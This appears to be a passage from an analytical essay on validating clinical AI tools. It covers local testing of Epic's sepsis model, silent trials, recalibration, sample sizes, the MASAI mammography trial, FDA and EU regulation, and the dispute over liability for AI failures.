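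Replacing external validation entirely with local testing seems a mistake. A hospital can't run its own trial of every product on the market, and results from elsewhere help it decide which ones to try. Van Calster and colleagues want a tool tested at many sites and then in a local study before use. Taken strictly, the argument from settings would also discount a hospital's own test from last year, because the setting has changed slightly since then. In practice people have to judge how similar two settings need to be, and a hospital usually resembles itself a year ago more than it resembles another hospital.

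### The second Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first version used the same weighted sum at every hospital. Version 2 combines many small decision trees, and each health system can fine-tune it to fit its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

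In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters (emergency visits and admissions) at four American health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The researchers used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. They counted an encounter as flagged if any score before the onset of sepsis reached the threshold, and they set each health system's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

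| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

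(The shares with sepsis leave out patients who developed it in their first hour, before a blood count was available.)

This time the AUROCs were close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own three test sites. But one hospital's threshold did not work well at the other. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

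Michigan's PPV of 0.13 follows from its other figures. Of every 10,000 encounters there, 410 involve sepsis, and the model flags 60% of them, or 246. It also flags 17% of the other 9,590, or about 1,630. Only 246 of the roughly 1,876 flagged encounters therefore involve sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

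At every site, version 1 ran silently while version 2 produced the alerts, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV from 0.07 to 0.14. Its AUROC at its best site (0.84) was higher than version 2's at its worst (0.82). This strongly supports local testing, because the hospital mattered about as much as the model, even though the researchers used the same definition and method of analysis throughout.

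Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that starts before a patient is admitted. Sepsis began in the emergency department in 72% of cases at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon. Michigan and Oregon each contributed one large academic hospital, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses and longer stays.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence about local validation. First, all four systems had fine-tuned the model, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning and how much from the new design. Second, staff were already receiving alerts from version 2. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so an alert could make the model's prediction come true. The share of patients with sepsis didn't change after the switch, which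 suggests that this effect was small. Testing both versions without showing staff the alerts would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

### How definitions and counting change the result

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained version 2 on about 250,000 earlier encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. They then ran it silently at the system's nine hospitals and compared its scores for 198,494 new encounters with three definitions of sepsis. The last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, a kind of average PPV.

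| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality to Medicare | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The patients and the scores are the same in every row. SEP-1 gives the best AUROC. Sepsis-3, the definition used in training, gives the best precision, partly because it counts more patients as having sepsis. A vendor and a hospital could therefore quote correct figures for the same model that differ by 0.09. A hospital should choose the definition that fits what it wants staff to do. For instance, if an alert is meant to start antibiotics, the definition should identify patients who need them.

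The choice of patients affects the AUROC even more. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and including these easier cases raised the AUROC. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, it was only 0.75 under the Sepsis-3 definition.

Results also depend on whether researchers count patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, a network of three hospitals near Boston. The researchers ran version 2 silently and without fine-tuning, at the threshold of 25 that Epic suggested for initial evaluation.

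The researchers first counted each stay once, using the patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or the highest of the whole stay if sepsis never occurred. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. They then checked, hour by hour, whether each patient's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, and averaged the results. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

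Tuttle and colleagues think that counting by patient overstates the model's performance. Half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, so the model had little time to give them a false alarm, while patients with sepsis typically stayed for about a week. Counting by patient also leaves out false alarms raised well before the onset of sepsis. The hourly method only compares patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time, which is a harder test and closer to what a nurse on the ward faces.

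The other two studies found a smaller gap. For individual predictions, Wong and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 looking 12 hours ahead, and Dutta and colleagues reported 0.84 looking eight hours ahead. Tuttle and colleagues' model may have done worse because nobody had fine-tuned it, or their hourly averages may be a stricter measure. But all three studies point to many false alerts. At Wong and colleagues' sites, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

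Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after one goes off. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the model's AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms often occur in patients who later develop sepsis, and that muting then hides the useful alert. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should test the model with muting on.

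### Testing a tool before it goes live

A hospital should write down, before it sees any results, which patients it will include, how it will define the disease, whether it will count patients or alerts, and what result would make it reject the tool. Otherwise staff who want the tool can pick whichever analysis favours it.

The hospital can then run the tool on its own past records. This retrospective test is quick and cheap because the hospital already knows the diagnoses, and a tool that fails it needs no further testing. But stored records can differ from what the tool receives in live use. For example, a blood result may be recorded under the time a nurse took the sample, although the laboratory finished the analysis two hours later. The retrospective test would then give the tool the result two hours earlier than it would be available in live use.

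A silent trial removes this problem, because the tool runs on live data while clinicians treat patients without seeing its output. *The silent trial* describes one such test, of a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether a child with a swollen kidney will need surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney. No retrospective test on the original images could have revealed this fault.

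The main cause was the file format, and differences in the patients' ages and in which kidney was affected explained very little. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. JPEG compression slightly alters an image, and the model had probably come to depend on those alterations. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the AUROC rose to 0.84. The team then retrained the model with the new cases included and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUROC was 0.92.

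*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using a silent trial to check not only the tool's accuracy but also how often inputs are missing, how long the tool takes to respond, and how often it is run on patients it was not designed for. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British team ran a silent trial of chest X-ray software and used the results to configure the software and prepare its safety documents.

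Hospitals have little guidance on running such trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, found that the methods vary widely and nobody has standardised them. CANAIRI, an international group, is now drafting guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the group, describes the shortage of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap.

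A hospital can use the scores from the silent trial to set its own threshold. The kidney team had chosen a threshold on earlier data to give a sensitivity of 90%. Fixing the file format restored most of the AUROC, but the same threshold then gave a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of only 26%, so it flagged about three-quarters of the kidneys that didn't need surgery. A hospital should choose its threshold on one group of patients and measure sensitivity and specificity on another, because a threshold looks better than it is on the patients used to choose it.

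**Recalibrating the risks.** If doctors will read the score as a probability, it has to match what happens at their hospital. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a doctor who suggests a biopsy whenever the risk of serious prostate cancer is at least 10%. A model that overestimates the risk would lead to many unnecessary biopsies. The usual correction works on the log-odds of the risk, log(p / (1 − p)):

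log-odds of the new risk = a + b × log-odds of the old risk

The hospital estimates a and b from its own patients. The number a moves all the predicted risks up or down, and b makes them more or less extreme. The invented Alzheimer's tool came from a clinic where half the patients had the disease and went to a hospital where 2% did. If nothing else has changed, b is 1 and a is log(2/98), or −3.89. A score of 0.90 then becomes 0.16, the correct risk worked out earlier. For the COVID-19 model, b averaged 0.5 across the 24 groups, so its predicted risks were too extreme. With b at 0.5 and a at 0, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 75%.

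Recalibration doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it can't improve the AUROC. If patients with the disease don't score higher than patients without it, the hospital needs to fine-tune the model or choose a different one. Fine-tuning changes many more numbers than a and b and usually takes far more data.

**Checking subgroups.** A threshold that suits patients on average may suit few of them individually. At Tufts, the threshold of 25 gave these results:

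| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 68% |

The model missed nearly two-thirds of the sepsis cases among younger patients and gave false alarms for about a third of older patients. Neither problem is visible in the overall sensitivity of 62% and specificity of 88%. Lowering the threshold for younger patients would catch more of their cases, and the specificity of 99% in that group is high enough to allow some extra false alarms.

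Subgroup results can also look better than the data justify. In the kidney team's second silent trial, the model's sensitivity for girls was 100%, but only six of the girls' kidneys needed surgery. Detecting all six is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%.

**Deciding whether to go live.** One way to set the rule is to ask how many false alarms staff would accept for each case the tool finds. Net benefit turns the answer into a number:

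net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / patients

Here w is the harm of one false alarm relative to the benefit of finding one case. If staff would accept up to four false alarms per case, w is 1/4. For Michigan's 10,000 encounters, the net benefit is then (246 − 1,630/4) / 10,000, or about −0.016. A negative result means the hospital would do better without the alerts, at least at that threshold. With the same w, Oregon and Emory, which have about three false alarms per case, would benefit, and MetroHealth would break even. If staff accepted nine false alarms per case, all four systems would benefit.

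So the same model can pass at one hospital and fail at another because the hospitals differ in their patients or in how much time their staff have. The result also depends on the method of counting. If the hospitals counted every alert and looked only 12 hours ahead, none of the four would pass even at nine false alarms per case. Dutta and colleagues found a net benefit only at low risk thresholds, where false alarms carry little weight.

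Passing such a test doesn't by itself justify using the tool on patients. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a September 2026 paper on tools for surgical patients, recommends more testing for tools whose use has greater consequences. A program that reorders a radiologist's reading list needs less evidence than one that prompts doctors to give a drug.

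### How many patients a test needs

A local test is useful only if it includes enough patients with the disease. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, give the standard formula. To estimate a sensitivity of about s to within L in either direction, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs

cases = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / L²

To estimate a sensitivity near 0.90 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, a hospital needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 confirmed cases. If 1% of its patients have the disease, it needs about 13,800 patients to find that many cases. Measuring a specificity of 0.90 equally precisely takes only about 140 patients, since almost all of them are free of the disease. Halving the margin to 0.025 would quadruple the numbers for sensitivity, to about 550 cases and 55,000 patients.

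A margin of 0.05 is about the widest worth using. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) suggests a confidence interval no wider than 0.1 in total, which is a margin of 0.05 on either side. The number of cases needed also depends on the sensitivity itself. For a sensitivity near 0.60, like the sepsis model's, the formula gives about 369 cases at this margin.

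Estimating the PPV can require fewer patients. Under Whittle and colleagues' formula, Michigan would need about 5,800 encounters, or roughly three weeks' worth, to estimate its PPV of 0.13 to within 0.02. Staff would only have to check the patients the tool flags, whereas to measure sensitivity they would also have to find the cases it missed by checking people who seemed well. Few hospitals could check thousands of patients for a disease such as Alzheimer's. They could instead run the tool on 138 patients who already have a firm diagnosis, but those patients may be easier to recognise than those doctors have missed.

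Calibration is also hard to judge from a small sample. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100%. A hospital with one of the more extreme samples would have adjusted a model that needed no adjustment. A common rule of thumb is to use at least 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it to draw a calibration curve, though Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the sample size for each model and setting.

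### The objection from small hospitals

Many hospitals will never see enough cases to validate a tool themselves. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, a category for small, mostly rural hospitals in the United States. Together they had 102 Sepsis-3 cases in five and a half months, or about nine a month each. At that rate, one of them would need more than three years to collect 369 cases, and by then its patients, its equipment and perhaps the model would have changed. Small hospitals are also the least likely to employ someone who can do the analysis. Requiring every hospital to validate every tool could leave small hospitals' patients without tools that would have helped them.

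Hospitals in a region could pool their results without sharing patients' records. In the study by Wong and colleagues, each health system analysed its own data and passed on only the results. But pooling assumes the hospitals are alike, which supporters of local validation deny. As a compromise, a hospital could combine its own result with the regional average, giving its own result more weight the more cases it has. If the true sensitivity varies between hospitals in the region with a standard deviation of 0.05, a hospital that has measured a sensitivity near 0.60 in 50 cases should give its own figure about a third of the weight. With 369 cases, it should give its own figure about 80%.

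A small test is also better than none, because the worst failures are easy to see. The kidney model flagged every child's kidney in the silent trial, and a few dozen images would have been enough to notice this. A hospital that only needs to decide whether to use a tool may not need a precise estimate of its performance. If it requires a PPV of at least 20% and only 10 of the first 200 flagged patients have the disease, it can stop testing and reject the tool. Sadatsafavi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, calculated sample sizes based on how much the data would help the decision. In a case study of a COVID-19 model, this method required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely.

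Youssef and colleagues add that even a little local data can help adapt a model. This is true of recalibration, which estimates only two numbers. But a small hospital that uses all its cases to adapt the model has none left for testing the adapted version.

### What local tuning does to shared evidence

The other main objection is that local tuning makes it harder for hospitals to learn from each other. Version 1 of the sepsis model was the same everywhere, so Patel and colleagues could combine results from 11 sites and show that it fell short of Epic's claims. If 95 organisations each fine-tune version 2, there may be 95 different models under one name. Tuttle and colleagues give this as the reason their results are not directly comparable with those from Mass General Brigham. A vendor could also blame any bad result on the hospital's tuning.

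In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson says that the company's guidance recommends local validation and customisation. That advice is sound, but it moves much of the work and responsibility from Epic to the hospitals that buy the model.

A shared registry could preserve much of the evidence. Each hospital would record the model version, how it tuned the model, the threshold it used, how it defined the disease, whether it counted patients or alerts, and the results. Researchers could then study the tuning procedure rather than any single model and learn, for example, how many past patients a hospital needs before fine-tuning reliably helps. Vendors would have to let hospitals publish their results, including bad ones.

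Hospitals could also keep the untuned model running silently beside their own version and report results for both. Wong and colleagues' sites did almost this when they kept version 1 running in the background. The untuned model would give every hospital a common point of comparison, and the difference between the two would show what tuning had achieved. That is unclear at present because none of these studies ran the tuned and untuned models on the same patients. The untuned model's AUROC of 0.86 at Tufts, counted by patient, falls within the range of 0.82 to 0.92 that Wong and colleagues found with tuned models, but the patients and methods were different, so this doesn't show that tuning is useless.

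## The view that only evidence of benefit to patients is enough

A hospital can confirm that a tool is accurate on its own patients and still not know whether using it makes any of them healthier. Some researchers think the only way to find out is a prospective comparison, in which doctors treat some patients with the tool and similar patients without it, and researchers record what happens to both groups. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that regulatory clearance doesn't make a tool ready for use, and that its makers should first have to show a lasting benefit to patients.

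A less accurate tool may help patients more than a more accurate one if it leads doctors to treat patients they would otherwise have missed. Suppose doctors recognise 80 of every 100 cases of sepsis in time without any tool. Tool A flags the same 80 patients, perhaps because it relies on tests that doctors order only when they already suspect sepsis. Tool B flags only 50, including 15 of the 20 whom doctors would have missed. If both tools give the same number of false alarms, tool A looks better in a test of accuracy, with a sensitivity of 0.80 against 0.50, but it finds no patients whom doctors would have missed. If doctors act on 10 of tool B's 15 useful alerts, and early treatment saves one in ten of these patients, tool B saves one life per 100 cases.

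A retrospective test or a silent trial measures a tool's sensitivity and false alarms, but not how often doctors will act on its alerts or how much the treatment will then help. It also can't detect harm from the way people use the tool, such as nurses checking unflagged patients less often.

Comparing a hospital's death rate before and after it installs a tool gives weak evidence of the tool's effect, because staff, treatments and patients change over the same period. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance which patients, wards or whole hospitals get the tool, so the tool is the only systematic difference between the groups.

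### A search for trials of 1,357 devices

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for such evidence on every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
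| Main outcome centred on patients | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes include death, stroke, readmission to hospital, quality of life and the ability to manage daily activities. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another indirect outcome, and three measured effects on workflow. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a linked trial.

The search began with a program that looked in PubMed, an index of medical papers, for the names of devices and manufacturers together with outcome terms such as mortality and readmission. Another program collected trial registration numbers from the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device. The researchers then searched PubMed for papers that cited those numbers.

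The figure of 34 comes from the second step, which can miss later trials. A summary written at clearance can't mention a trial that starts afterward, and the PubMed search could find one only if the paper used one of the chosen outcome terms. The Swedish mammography trial described below tested software that already had FDA clearance, and the trial measured cancers diagnosed between screenings, so this method could easily have missed it. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't open every FDA summary, did not search systematically for unregistered studies and had no comparison group of devices without AI. The numbers 34 and 3 are therefore best read as minimums. However, the review describes all 34 trials as prospective, while its own table lists four as retrospective.

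Other counts suggest that strong evidence is rare. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Only 368 came with any details of a study, and six of those studies were randomised trials. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found reports of a formal clinical trial for 8.6% of devices. It found no reported clinical testing for 22.8%, which relied on their similarity to an earlier device.

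### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is one of the largest randomised trials of a diagnostic AI tool. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published its final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported results by then.

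Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains.

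The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some were already visible on the mammogram, while others grew quickly afterwards.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
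| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers that screening detected divided by the number of all cancers, including interval cancers. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so radiologists recalled about 790 women without cancer in each, and the PPV of a recall was about 0.30 with AI and 0.25 without it. AI support also cut the number of readings by 44%, which matters in a country short of breast radiologists.

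The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than standard reading, and the researchers decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher. The rate was 0.88 times the standard one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading met this criterion. ecancer reported that AI support reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but the data don't establish this, because the interval includes both a fall of 35% and a rise of 18%. Femtech Insider repeats another figure from Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, of 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers. This compares 43 cancers with 59, a difference that chance could also explain.

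The trial doesn't show how much patients gained from the extra detection. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred over the following two years. Many of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may have spared some women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 had not spread into the surrounding breast tissue, and some such cancers never do. Only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited, and the trial has not reported whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

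The evidence about scanners is narrower still, because all the images came from one type of mammography machine, at four screening sites in south-west Sweden. For a clinic with the same machine, the same version of the software and similar radiologists, the trial is strong evidence that AI-supported reading is safe. A clinic with another maker's machine has to assume that the scores mean the same thing there, and the score determines how many radiologists look at the images. If a different machine lowered every score slightly, some women who should have scored 10 would score 9, and only one radiologist would read their mammograms. Roschewitz and colleagues found large shifts of this kind between makers, but they tested a different model, so their result doesn't show that Transpara has the problem.

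The comparison may also not apply to other countries. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so replacing most second readings would save nothing there, and the gain in sensitivity could be larger or smaller.

### The case against requiring trials

Trials are slow. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results almost five years later. A hospital that buys the software now may get a different version from the one tested, and may have replaced its scanners in the meantime. Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that the version in a trial may be obsolete by the time the trial ends. If the tool works, patients elsewhere go without it while they wait for the results.

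Trials of rare outcomes also have to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of confirming a difference between two true rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If AI support really does reduce interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, confirming it would take nearly 600,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as in MASAI. A trial with deaths from breast cancer as its outcome would need years more follow-up as well.

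Supporters of trials can reply that a new version of a tool doesn't always need a new trial. If it detects the same cancers as the old version with no more false alarms, and radiologists use it in the same way, women will receive the same treatment and the benefit should carry over. An accuracy test on stored images is then enough. The same reasoning applies to a new scanner if the tool's scores match those from the old one. The reasoning fails when the new version detects additional cancers, because nobody knows whether treating them helps. MASAI found such cancers, so its accuracy results can't show whether patients benefit.

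Business groups argue that the evidence a tool needs should depend on the harm it could do. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to scale its requirements with risk and to give examples of when shadow-mode evaluation (a silent trial) would be sufficient. This is reasonable for a program that measures the volume of the hippocampus and shows its outline to a radiologist, who can see whether the outline is right. But a tool's label is a poor guide to its risk. Software that sorts patients by urgency makes no diagnosis, yet Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that legal and medical experts worry about this use because a program could underestimate how ill someone is without the attending doctor knowing.

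Abulibdeh and colleagues propose requirements in three stages. Before clearance, a company would test its device on past data from varied patients. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 people in ordinary clinical work. After clearance, it would run a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 people and patient-centred outcomes. The stages are sensible, but the minimum size should depend on the condition. Two groups of 1,000 patients are enough to detect a fall in deaths from 20% to 15%, as one might hope for in severe sepsis. In breast screening, 2,000 women would have only three or four interval cancers.

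A trial's result depends on its setting, just as sensitivity does. Doctors at one hospital may act on most alerts, while doctors at another have learned to ignore them. Supporters of local validation could argue that a trial at four Swedish sites doesn't remove the need to test the tool in Ohio. The best answer is to run trials at hospitals with different scanners and working habits and report each hospital's results separately. Few companies have a reason to pay for such trials when they can sell a tool without them.

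### What regulators require before use

American law doesn't require a trial for most of these tools. Of the 691 devices cleared up to 2023, 668 went through the 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That earlier product may have been cleared in the same way, so a long series of devices can be cleared with little clinical evidence. The other 23 went through either the De Novo pathway, which is for new kinds of device and requires independent evidence that they are safe and effective, or premarket approval, the strictest pathway, which is for the highest-risk devices.

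The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) describes what the agency would like to see in applications for AI devices. It covers devices from design to monitoring after sale. In April 2026 Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said that developers must train their algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate them in the same population, according to MedTech Dive (2026).

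The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and its recommendations are not binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA has made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year that began that month. It was a second-tier priority on the previous year's list.

The FDA has finished its guidance on predetermined change control plans (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). Normally a company that significantly changes a cleared device must apply again. With such a plan, the FDA agrees to certain changes in advance, and the company can make them without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). In the plan, the company describes the changes, how it will make and test them, and their risks.

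For example, a plan could let the maker of a mammography tool retrain it on images from a new scanner if the new version reaches a stated sensitivity and specificity on a fixed set of test images. This helps with acquisition shift because the maker can adapt the tool within weeks. But hospitals may then use a version that no trial has tested, so the plan should include a check that the new version flags largely the same patients as the old one.

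The FDA never reviews some software. In January 2026 it exempted some types of clinical decision support from device rules, MedTech Dive reports. Hospitals also build models for their own use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA head, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves.

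In the European Union, most diagnostic software needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. The maker must supply clinical evidence of benefit, but under the Medical Device Regulation that benefit can be an outcome related to diagnosis, so good evidence of accuracy can be enough.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes AI in medical devices that need such a certificate. Several of them concern inconsistent data:

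- Developers must use training and test data that represent the intended patients well enough and take account of the setting in which people will use the system.
- The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it.
- Hospitals must make sure that the input data suit the system's purpose, as far as they control those data.

None of these duties requires proof that patients do better, and none applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The 2028 date is a year later than the original one.

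### What the reporting standards ask

Doctors can judge a study only if it describes the data the tool received. Researchers have written checklists for this purpose, each for a different kind of study. Authors use these checklists to decide what to report, except for PROBAST+AI, which readers use to judge a study's quality.

| Standard | Kind of study | Acquisition | Missing or poor data |
|---|---|---|---|
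| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Development or testing of a prediction model | How and when the researchers measured the inputs, and how they processed and checked them | How the study handled gaps, and what users should do when an input is poor or unavailable |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | The same, for readers | Whether the researchers measured the inputs in a similar way for everyone | Whether the analysis handled gaps appropriately |
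| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | Where the data came from and how the researchers collected and prepared them | How the study handled missing results from the tool or the reference standard |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale use with real patients | How staff acquired the inputs and entered them into the tool | How the study handled missing and low-quality inputs |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | How the trial acquired and selected the inputs, and which version of the tool it used | How the trial identified and handled poor or unavailable inputs |

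The TRIPOD+AI item on unavailable inputs is especially useful. The team behind the hypothetical Alzheimer's tool would have had to state what a hospital should do for patients without a p-tau217 result, and might have noticed that substituting the training average was a bad idea.

Researchers who follow the reporting checklists have to disclose their methods but can choose which ones to use. They can comply by stating that they excluded everyone with a missing test, although the tool will be used on such patients. None of the standards sets a minimum number of scanners. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers need to report how performance varied between groups such as hospitals only if they examined it. Abulibdeh and colleagues want journals and funders to enforce CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, its counterpart for trial plans. This would make future trials easier to judge, but few of the cleared devices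 have a trial to report.

### The dispute over who answers for failures

When a tool without good evidence harms a patient, someone has to be held responsible. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which can produce text and images (FDA, 2026), and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. By October the comments had become a public dispute about responsibility.

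Groups representing doctors and hospitals told the FDA that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association has also argued that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff to manage complex AI systems. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring duties that ignore a product's risk.

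The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' group, divides the responsibility between doctors, developers and health systems. According to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), the AMA's framework also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party agrees to cover the other's legal losses. A vendor can use such a clause to pass the cost of its product's mistakes to the buyer.

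In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals that require their doctors to use a product would share responsibility for its errors.

Contracts can currently protect developers. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are now concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

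Developers are best equipped to evaluate only some aspects of their tools. A developer knows which scanners and file types were used for its training data, and can make the tool reject others. Such a check would have stopped the kidney model from flagging every child when the images arrived as PNG files. But only the hospital knows when it has replaced a scanner, changed a protocol or stopped ordering a test, and only it has the patients on whom to measure the effect. It seems fairest to hold each party responsible for the failures it could have prevented. Developers would have to state which inputs their tools can handle, and hospitals would have to stay within those limits and report changes.

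Shielding doctors completely would also weaken one of the few pressures on hospitals to ask for better evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues want liability rules to make clear that using a poorly validated tool puts doctors and institutions at risk as well as patients. The AMA's best counterexample is a tool that recommends a plausible treatment from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The doctor may have no way to check what data the tool used, and it would be unfair to blame them for trusting it. If the tool listed the results it had used and those it had estimated, the doctor could at least order the missing test.

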